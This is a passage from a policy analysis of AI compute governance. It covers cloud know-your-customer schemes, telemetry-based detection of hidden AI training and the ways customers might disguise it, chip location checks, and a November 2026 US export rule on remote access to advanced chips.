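The scheme sets a threshold in total operations. Providers can work out how many operations a customer has used without looking at its data, because they bill by the chip-hour and know which chips they rent out. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Providers would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold so that they could finish their checks before a customer reached it. A customer that reached the threshold unchecked would lose access.

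Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about what INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia could perform in 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the number of hours on an H100 would be

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 14 million

A customer with 5,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 117 days, with warnings after 58 and 94 days, while one with eight H100s would need 200 years. A high threshold therefore affects very few customers. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to catch only a handful of models at first, since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Orders of that size already go through a sales team, which wants to be sure the customer can pay.

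Egan and Heim also expected customers to fall into two groups, one far below the threshold and one well above it. INF Tech would fit neither group, because a 90-day run on its cluster would stay just under the threshold. The provider knows how many hours it has rented out but not necessarily how hard the chips were working. If it assumed they ran at peak speed, INF Tech would cross the threshold after 40 days. According to Egan and Heim, developers also use two to four times as much compute as the final training run needs, because they experiment along the way. A threshold on rented compute therefore applies to smaller models than the same threshold on training runs would.

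The threshold would need regular revision. Egan and Heim cite estimates that the compute used for training doubles every six to twelve months. At that pace it grows 8- to 64-fold in three years, so a threshold fixed at the 2023 frontier would by now cover many developers well behind the leaders. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

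The provider would then check the company's identity by asking for its proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers, and comparing the answers with government registries. To check ownership, it would ask for every beneficial owner's nationality, date of birth, home address and government identity number. Egan and Heim think companies could supply most of this easily, because their banks already ask for it. The provider would also ask what the customer wants the compute for and look into any subletting.

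The provider would then record each decision to grant or deny compute above the threshold. It would report to the government only those customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as being on a US sanctions list, having directors with strong ties to a country of concern, heavy data traffic to or from such a country, money of unclear origin, and requests for far more compute than today's leading models need.

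The last step, refusal, is narrow in Egan and Heim's proposal. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because they thought it would reduce US providers' market share. They recommended requiring a licence only when a company on the Entity List wants compute above the threshold. A provider would have identified and probably reported a Chinese developer that was not on the list, then served it unless the government ordered the provider to stop. KYC lets a government learn who the customers are, but a separate rule has to determine which of them a provider must turn away.

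### The evidence from banking

Most of these steps come from the rules against money laundering. American banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) receives the reports and enforces the rules.

The history Egan and Heim recount suggests that banks comply when they expect penalties. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks met them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. The penalty also made customers more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones. Congress eventually made this practice, called structuring, a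 crime.

This is good evidence that fines produce reports, but it does not show how much money laundering the reports prevent. That is much harder to measure because, as with chip smuggling, nobody knows how much goes undetected.

The costs are better documented. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. These figures cover much more than identity checks. FinCEN's budget for 2024 was $229 million.

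Checking customers could be far cheaper for cloud providers than for banks, because banks have to check millions of ordinary customers and a cloud provider might have to check only a few dozen very large ones. But banking has international support that compute lacks. The Financial Action Task Force, set up by the G7 in 1989, writes common standards and lists countries that fail to meet them. In addition, 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim wanted a similar body for compute. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that oversight through cloud providers will succeed only if many countries adopt it, since AI developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

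### The rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024

The US government first took up know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reporting requirements for AI training and duties for foreign resellers.

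The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule for IaaS providers. Its legal authority was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Violators could have faced civil or criminal penalties under the act.

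Providers would have had to collect basic details from every new customer but verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The requirements had no minimum size and covered even free trials. The details included the means of payment, the IP addresses used to access the account, and the names of anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the customer or had substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and certify every year that their procedures were up to date.

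The proposal did not require providers to ask customers who their ultimate parent was, though that matters most under the chip controls. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware would have counted as a US person. If thousands of investors held the parent's shares, nobody would have held 25 per cent of them, and the provider would have had to look for someone with "substantial control", a term on which BIS was still asking for comments. If the provider chose a manager living in California, she too would have been a US person, and the account could have escaped the rule entirely. Heim and colleagues wanted the checks to also cover domestic customers who reached frontier levels of compute. They aimed to spot safety risks at home, but the change would also have closed this gap.

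Providers would also have had to report any foreign person who trained a large AI model on their services, if the model might be useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce defined such models broadly and left the technical criteria for later. Morrison Foerster thought the definition could cover all sufficiently large models. That seems right, since the definition included any model that could help find software vulnerabilities or write disinformation.

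Each provider would have decided when to refuse or close an account it could not verify. Commerce could also have restricted accounts for a particular foreigner or a whole country after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company that identified itself correctly could generally still have trained its model.

Cloud companies and others had raised most of their objections in 2021, when Commerce asked for comments on the first order and the plan did not yet include AI reporting. Many of the 21 commenters expected substantial compliance costs. Some doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get past them. Others warned that foreign customers would move to non-American providers if Commerce could cut off their access.

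Commerce made several concessions. It let providers design their own checks according to risk, and it dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim would have required. It also accepted the argument that the order did not extend to American providers' foreign subsidiaries. CSET had pointed out the same gap in the export rules on US persons. Those rules do not directly bind separately established foreign subsidiaries, although they do bind Americans who work there. The proposal also would not have applied directly to foreign providers such as Indosat, Datasection or Megaspeed.

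The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to require training reports and removed most of the basis for the duties on resellers. The emergency behind the 2021 order continued, according to a March 2025 notice on govinfo, the government's publications site, so Commerce could still require the identity checks, though it is unclear whether it intends to.

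### What the checks would cost

Commerce estimated that its proposal would cost from $0.27 million a year, if it affected about 25 providers, to $171.7 million, if it affected 1,837 firms. The higher count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which Commerce did not expect to sell cloud services. The high estimate works out to about $93,000 per firm.

The range is wide, and both ends rest on doubtful assumptions. Commerce assumed that each new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, and that a firm would open 100 to 1,000 such accounts a year. The four companies that dominate the market surely open many more. At $39 each, 100,000 accounts would cost $3.9 million. Twenty minutes would hardly be enough to trace ownership from Singapore through the Cayman Islands to Beijing. The estimate also leaves out foreign resellers' costs and any business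 that US providers would have lost.

With a high threshold, providers could afford to be much more thorough. If a lawyer spent 100 hours investigating a customer, at the $157 an hour that Commerce assumed, the check would cost $15,700, or 0.03 per cent of a $50 million contract. Egan and Heim suggested light checks on all IaaS customers and a full investigation of those above the threshold.

### Ways round the checks

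A provider that sells through a reseller may know only the reseller. Tencent, for example, reportedly dealt with Datasection through a third party. Commerce's proposal would have let US providers work only with foreign resellers that checked customers' identities to the same standard as the providers themselves. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The approach was untested, and Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were because providers keep that information private. Providers would also have had to rely largely on the reseller's own description of its checks.

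Shell companies are a problem even when a provider deals with its customer directly, because a company with no business of its own can hide the one behind it. Egan and Heim hoped that a shared registry would help. From January 2024, FinCEN was to collect the names of the people who control companies registered in the United States. In March 2025, however, it exempted companies formed there, which were most of those it had meant to cover. Even a complete American registry would have contained little about shells in Singapore or the Cayman Islands. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials themselves investigate large customers, which seems practical while there are so few.

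Customers can also stay below a threshold by splitting their orders, much as bank customers split deposits. A developer that used 45 per cent of the threshold at each of three providers would have 135 per cent in total without triggering a warning. Training one model at three distant sites at once is inefficient, because the chips need fast connections to one another. The developer could instead train at one provider for some weeks, save the half-finished model and continue at the next, with little loss of speed.

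The proposed response is to add up everything a customer rents. This should be feasible within a single provider, since providers already look for customers who open several accounts to get around their terms. Doing it across providers would require competitors to share customer information, which may conflict with US antitrust law. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of information on cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. The method finds only matching names, so a developer using a different shell company at each provider would go unnoticed unless the lists included owners. It is unknown whether cloud providers could run such a system at scale.

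Small providers may have no staff to do the checks. Commerce refused to exempt them, because a hacker needs only one server, but it would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's procedures. Exempting providers below a certain size makes more sense when the concern is large-scale training. A provider with 500 H100s would need more than three years to supply one customer with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so exempting it would do little harm. The threshold should be based on the number of chips, since a company with few employees can own thousands of them. Egan and Heim expected the burden of their scheme to fall mainly on companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have large compliance departments, but many of the rentals reported since then involve much smaller firms.

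Some of those firms also have little reason to look closely at a customer who provides most of their revenue. Egan and Heim propose substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them, both borrowed from banking. The Bank of Boston case suggests the fines would get providers to carry out the checks. But even an honest provider would struggle to verify how a correctly identified customer intends to use the chips.

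## Observing what rented chips are used for

A provider can learn a good deal about what a customer does with rented chips without opening the customer's files. Most of the information comes from records the provider already keeps for billing and maintenance. These records show quite reliably how much computing power a customer had, but they are a weaker guide to what the customer did with it, especially if the customer has a reason to hide that.

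### What providers record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. They describe four kinds of data, besides the details that identify a customer.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
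| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | By changing how the work runs, probably at some cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some do | In the same way |
| Content | Programs, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves the data centre, and they usually charge for storage. A chatbot with many users exchanges data with the internet all day, whereas a training run can go on for weeks with little outside traffic. Training runs tend to save the partly trained model at intervals, which causes regular bursts of writing to storage.

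### The upper limit from billing data

Billing data are enough to work out the largest number of operations a customer could have performed. At the H100's peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, an hour on one chip yields at most

990 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days pays for 7.2 million chip-hours and cannot have performed more than

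(7.2 × 10⁶) × (3.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The calculated limit on how much computation a customer could have done holds whatever programs they ran. It doubles if the customer used 8-bit numbers, so a cautious provider would base the calculation on the fastest format suitable for training. The actual amount is usually less than half the limit.

This calculation works well for ruling customers out. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The customer with 5,000 chips could not have reached that threshold in 60 days, even with 8-bit numbers, so the provider could have ignored the account. If the calculated maximum is above the threshold, the provider learns much less from the bill, because the customer may have spent the hours on one large run, on twenty small ones or on serving users.

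Heim and colleagues illustrate the 10²⁶-operation threshold with a customer that runs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak speed. But that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. About 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in the same time and at the same speed, so a provider that used the example as a guide would overlook smaller customers who could cross it.

Another recommendation is that providers record the speed of each customer's cluster as well as its total use. A developer could split a training run among three providers, renting 38,000 H100s from each in turn for 30 days. Each provider would see only a third of the total use, but it would also see a cluster fast enough to complete the whole run in 90 days.

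A provider needs measurements from the hardware to estimate how many operations a customer actually performed. Many chips count the instructions they execute, and memory traffic gives another estimate. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a conservative upper bound on hidden computation from power measurements, but leaves open how tight the bound can be made. Such a bound would be most useful to a regulator that did not trust the provider's bills.

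### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues argue that providers could help governments oversee AI as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

A cloud provider acting as a securer protects its customers' models and data from theft, using guards, locks, up-to-date firmware, firewalls and barriers between different customers' work. Heim and colleagues think that good providers can already stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. Security also matters to chip controls because a developer that can steal a finished model has less need to rent chips to train one.

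Record keeping is the easiest role, because providers already hold most of the data and would mainly need rules on what to keep and when to hand it over. Verification takes more effort, because the provider would have to check who the customer is, what type of work it is running and how much compute that work uses. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare their plans, automatically comparing the declarations with measurements, and investigating mismatches.

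A cloud provider can already enforce the rules by closing a customer's account, reducing its allocation or pausing its work. It cannot block one model while letting the customer run others, because it would have to look at the customer's programs to tell the models apart.

All four roles require a willing provider. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to an AI developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports. They suggest spot checks, protection for whistle-blowers and possibly licences for providers. A company as dependent on one customer as Datasection would have the same incentive.

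### Telling training from inference

In each step of training, the chips run the model on some data (the forward pass), calculate how its parameters should change (the backward pass) and then change them (the optimiser update). Inference, running a finished model, needs only the forward pass. In a large training run, the chips also pause at every step to exchange results. These differences affect how much power the chips draw and when, so software may be able to recognise training without access to the program.

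Early experiments produced promising results, but under easy conditions. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers built on records of more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

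Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a much harder test, in which one of the adversaries considered was a cloud customer hiding training from its provider. They built a classifier from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, using nine readings that Nvidia's management software reports once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory in use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 chips serving users could face about 300 false alarms at a time, unless longer observation ruled them out.

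In 421 of the 1,404 runs, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent on types of disguise absent from its training data, and 92.2 per cent on those designed by someone who knew how it worked. The worst results, between 43 and 87 per cent, were in the latter group. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that neither window was mostly training. Another was to run a copy of the classifier and train only while the copy did not detect it.

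Once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the classifier's training data, it caught that disguise every time. A real provider would first have to discover the disguise some other way, so the results on unfamiliar disguises are a better guide to how the classifier would do in practice. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to favour the monitor in the long run, because training on a text takes about three times as much computation as processing it. But the provider can use this ratio only if it knows how much text went through the chips. Otherwise, a customer could explain its electricity use by claiming three times as many users as it has.

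Whoever controls the machine's software can also falsify the software readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

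Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth was diluted low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added parameters in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of these runs. An extra rule that looks for a brief dip in power during the optimiser update raised detection to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind. The method that was hardest to detect adjusts an existing model, which is somewhat reassuring for chip controls because training a new one takes far more compute.

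The disguises also reduce training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. A developer that loses half its speed has to rent twice as many chip-hours to train the same model. This doubles its bill and the upper limit that the provider calculates from that bill, which makes the developer more conspicuous.

A regulator probably cannot put a sensor on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one power meter for a whole facility could detect training instead. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results together, roughly once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. In their simulations, a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time.

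Of eight ways to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detection method. The most effective version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still detected 87 per cent of the runs. In a small experiment with real training, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

These figures are the least certain of the three sets, because Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power data and a single job accounted for 90 per cent of the peak power used for AI computing. Power data from a data centre with many tenants would be harder to interpret, though a provider could meter each large customer's racks separately. The method also detects any regular cycle, so it might flag a job that uses a finished model to process a large batch of documents.

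### Checking a customer's declaration

If a customer declares its work in advance, the provider does not have to anticipate every disguise. The provider records how the chips behave during the declared work and raises an alarm when they behave differently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a very small model. The detector was given data only from inference and idle chips, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

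The detector's weak point is the initial recording used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows in that recording, the detector missed all the training in one of the hidden runs. A dishonest customer would need only about a minute and a half of training during the recording to hide such a run. The provider would get no warning, because the altered detector raised fewer false alarms than before and still detected training that ran openly.

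Kimpson did not test a customer that adjusts its disguise in response to the detector. The method also seems better suited to a company that serves one model all year than to a developer whose engineers try something new every day.

None of these experiments involved a real customer with money at stake, or a cluster close to the size of those in Johor. Rahman and Tajdari, whose largest machines had eight chips, caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised runs that used several chips, partly because the traffic between chips revealed the training. This suggests that large runs may be easier to detect than small ones, but nobody has published a test on thousands of chips.

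### Language models, recommender systems and the size of runs

The November 2026 rule exempts recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. None of the experiments tried to tell them apart from language models. This may be possible, because recommender systems often look up entries in enormous tables and so use memory differently. But some newer ones are designed much like language models, and a customer that benefits from the exemption has a motive to make its work look exempt. ByteDance, probably the biggest tenant in Johor, has uses for both recommender systems and language models.

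Providers should find it easier to tell one large run from many small ones. Chips that work on the same model exchange data constantly, and the provider's network equipment records which machines are communicating. If 5,000 chips form a single group, they are probably doing one job, whereas ten groups of 500 that never communicate with each other are probably doing ten. Heim and colleagues consider such traffic a sign of shared work even when the provider cannot tell what the work is.

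The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may grow harder to separate, and notes that developers increasingly improve results by giving a finished model more compute while it answers. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. A developer that is hiding nothing might therefore produce long stretches of inference with short training updates in between, a pattern much like the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting.

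### Managed, bare-metal and confidential rental

How much a provider can see also depends on what it rents out.

| Type of rental | Chips, hours, power and traffic | Readings from inside the machines | Programs and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Visible | Visible | Pass through the provider's software, though contracts limit its use of them |
| Virtual machines | Visible | Often visible | Off limits by contract, but technically within reach |
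| Bare metal | Visible | The customer controls the software that reports them | Off limits by contract, and harder to reach |
| Confidential computing | Visible | Depends on the design | Encrypted |

With a managed service, the provider can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of text, without estimating how busy the chips were. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

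Bare-metal rentals are harder to monitor because the customer usually controls the machine's operating system, and could send the provider false readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. Some virtual machines cause the same problem by giving the customer direct control of the chip. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the operating system, so their results would apply to bare metal only if the chips produced tamper-resistant readings. Without those, the provider can still use its own power meters and network switches, but researchers have tested these measurements least on real clusters.

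Confidential computing encrypts data even while the chip is processing it, so the provider cannot read it despite owning the machine. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD support it, and customers use it to protect trade secrets. Some oversight is still possible because only the content is hidden. The provider knows how many chips the customer has, for how long, and how much power they draw.

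The chip can also help a customer prove facts about its work. It computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. According to Heim and colleagues, customers might use this to prove that they ran a certain safety test, or that they did or did not use certain training data, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar suggestion.

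In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that no one had fully validated these methods in commercial use. A proof covers only the chips that produce it. A customer with 5,000 chips could prove that 4,000 of them ran an approved program and leave out the rest, so the provider would have to check the proofs against its list of allocated chips.

### Location verification

Congress has given more attention to where chips are than to how they are used. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to set up location checks for advanced chips and study further safeguards. Chip makers would have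 to report credible information about diversion.

The bill does not prescribe a method. The Greek news site Liberal.gr (2025) describes the one that some experts favour. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers, and the delay sets a maximum distance between them. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server in Johor within four thousandths of a second, it is at most

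300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away

An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Satellite positioning would be less suitable because its signals are easy to fake and often do not get through data centre walls.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could send the signals through other computers. This would defeat a system that relied on internet addresses. It would do little against one that measured delay, since a detour can only make a chip seem further away. To make a chip seem closer, the smuggler would need a device near the server to answer in its place. A secret key inside each chip should prevent this as long as nobody extracts it.

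Hoefer's other objection is much stronger. He points out that a chip in Singapore could be running ordinary services for an American company or training models for a middleman with links to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. INF Tech is in Shanghai, but the chips it uses in Indonesia would pass every location check because they are where their owner says they are.

Location checks could still help with rentals indirectly. If Megaspeed's missing chips could respond to these checks, investigators would know within minutes whether they were in China or Malaysia. A verified list of the chips at each site would also make it harder for a dishonest provider to leave chips out of its records.

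### What providers can find out today

| Question | Can a provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many chips did the customer have, and for how long? | Yes, from billing data |
| Could the customer have exceeded a given number of operations? | Yes, for the chips it rented from that provider |
| Did the chips work as one group? | Probably, from network traffic |
| Was the customer training a model, if it made no effort to hide this? | Probably, though tests on large clusters are lacking |
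| Did the customer run only the work it declared? | Only if the customer cooperates, and its initial recording was honest |
| Which program or training data did it use? | Only if the customer cooperates, with methods still in development |
| Was it training a model under a careful disguise? | Not reliably |
| Was the model a language model or a recommender system? | Not yet |

No measurement of the chips can show what a model is for. Training a shopping assistant and training a model to sort intelligence reports can take the same number of operations and use the same program. Under BIS's guidance of May 2025, the need for a licence depended on knowing the model's purpose. A provider could not have learned this from power meters or billing records and would have had to rely on what it knew about the customer, such as its owners, contracts and employees.

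## What the United States rule of November 2026 requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Under this rule, the need for a licence depends mainly on how much computing power a data centre abroad provides and where the company that benefits has its headquarters, rather than on what a model is for. The rule therefore treats a Chinese retailer that trains a shopping assistant the same as a military contractor. It also applies to running finished models, whereas BIS's guidance of May 2025 covered only training.

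The rule allows large rentals to Chinese companies if BIS grants a licence. BIS will decide on applications case by case and could attach conditions to a rental. The rule also creates a separate licence requirement for five countries, tightens the controls on chip factories and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Its text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

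### The control on data centres

A new section of the Export Administration Regulations, 744.24, covers renting. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a covered chip if the supplier knows the chip is going to a data centre that provides significant computing power, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22. Besides China, Iran and North Korea, they include Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

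The data centre can be anywhere, but a licence is required only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. The section therefore does not seem to cover chips that a provider buys and installs in the United States. BIS describes the targets as overseas and foreign data centres.

Exporters identify controlled products by classification codes. The main codes here are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. According to Morrison Foerster, the section also covers related products listed under other codes, and associated software and technology, but not the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which extends the regulations to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology. Nvidia's chips are therefore not exempt just because TSMC makes them in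 Taiwan.

As elsewhere in the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier that sells 5,000 chips to a provider whose only known customer is in Beijing could hardly claim ignorance. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the test applies at the time of the transaction and includes how the data centre is expected to be used later. BIS can also notify a party that particular items carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in such a data centre, and the party then needs a licence whatever it previously believed.

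"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Since TPP measures speed, the length of the rental makes no difference. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, though it uses only 48,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 750 for five years uses almost 33 million and stays below it.

It is less clear whether a data centre must add together the chips used by all its Chinese customers. BIS refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies", and the law firms' summaries vary in the same way. Ten unrelated start-ups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, even though each is well below it. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS clarifies the point.

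Operators must also count "linked data centres" together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's version has "or" instead of "and", so any one of these functions would be enough. That makes the category much larger, because a cloud provider might copy data between sites for safety without running a single job across them. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) warns that a distributed cloud can fall under the rule even if no single site exceeds the threshold.

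A data centre can also come under the rule after its chips have arrived. If it starts to provide more than the threshold to a restricted company, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence, even if that party had no part in the original export. This extends the idea from May 2025 that a change of use can count as an in-country transfer. Whether the statute supports that idea is a separate question.

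Morrison Foerster notes that the regulations' *de minimis* exception does not apply. Normally, it can exempt a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up only a small part of the product's value, often up to 25 per cent. A re-exporter that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on the exception, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into an expensive foreign machine.

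### What suppliers must tell and ask their buyers

A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the buyer that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorisation. According to National Law Review, the supplier must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The notice is useful in enforcement because a data centre that has received one can't easily claim it thought the rules ended at delivery.

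The supplier must also find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, and keep records of those checks. The checks should show whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. For example, Datasection has not publicly named its largest customer, but its server suppliers would now have to ask Datasection about that customer.

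If the data centre will not answer, National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before it ships. Katten goes further and writes that the exporter is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. The shipment has to wait under either reading, but under Katten's, an exporter that ships anyway would find it much harder to defend itself.

The supplier's duty is mainly to investigate before selling. This gives suppliers a strong reason to collect information that providers have kept to themselves, although BIS would not automatically receive all of it. The duty's effect also depends on whether the supplier wants the information. Nvidia could stop selling to a provider that would not cooperate and find other buyers, but a small server dealer with one large customer might prefer a vague assurance.

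### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold to restricted companies before publication has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions".

This penalty is a little odd, since one would expect an unlicensed service simply to be a violation. It was probably chosen because a data centre that carries on as before makes no new export or transfer that could require a licence. But nearly every operator will eventually want more American chips, so the threat to its future supply is serious.

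Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves unclear which arrangements get the 90 days. A provider that signed a contract in October 2026 for chips arriving in January had no service in operation before the rule was published. A provider that was renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company that now wants 2,000 did have a service in operation, but it was below the threshold. Neither case seems to fit the wording well. Operators also have to obtain the licence within 90 days, so applying in time may not be enough if BIS is slow.

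Some operators will hesitate to apply. A provider whose Chinese tenant uses more than half of its data centre would have to describe in its application what BIS now regards as a violation of its 2023 rule. The provider could point to BIS's more relaxed guidance of May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that, under that guidance, genuine data-centre operators acting consistently with the regulations did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice".

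Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a separate grace period of 30 days, subject to conditions.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which BIS thinks do not pose the same threat to national security. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report it to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney.

The exemption could greatly benefit ByteDance, whose video app depends on recommendations. But it covers a type of system, and most large tenants run more than one type. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s and uses 4,500 for recommendations and 500 for language models. If only the 500 count, it needs no licence. But the company could move chips between the two uses overnight, and providers have no tested way to distinguish those uses from outside. A careful provider would at least want a written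 declaration and physically separate machines for the exempt work.

Morrison Foerster is also unsure how the exemption fits with the 90-day deadline. A data centre that served a recommender system before publication may not need a licence, but the wording on existing services refers broadly to significant compute.

### Ownership, control and models made for others

Law firms describe the restricted customers differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies located in a restricted country, or owned or controlled by people or companies there. BIS's description of section 744.24 is narrower. It consistently names the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent, and mentions ownership and control only as something to investigate. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To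 Advanced Chips* (2026) is close to BIS's description, with the wording "ultimately owned by a company headquartered in" such a country.

BIS's wording should prevail, so ownership or control by itself is not enough. This matters in at least three situations:

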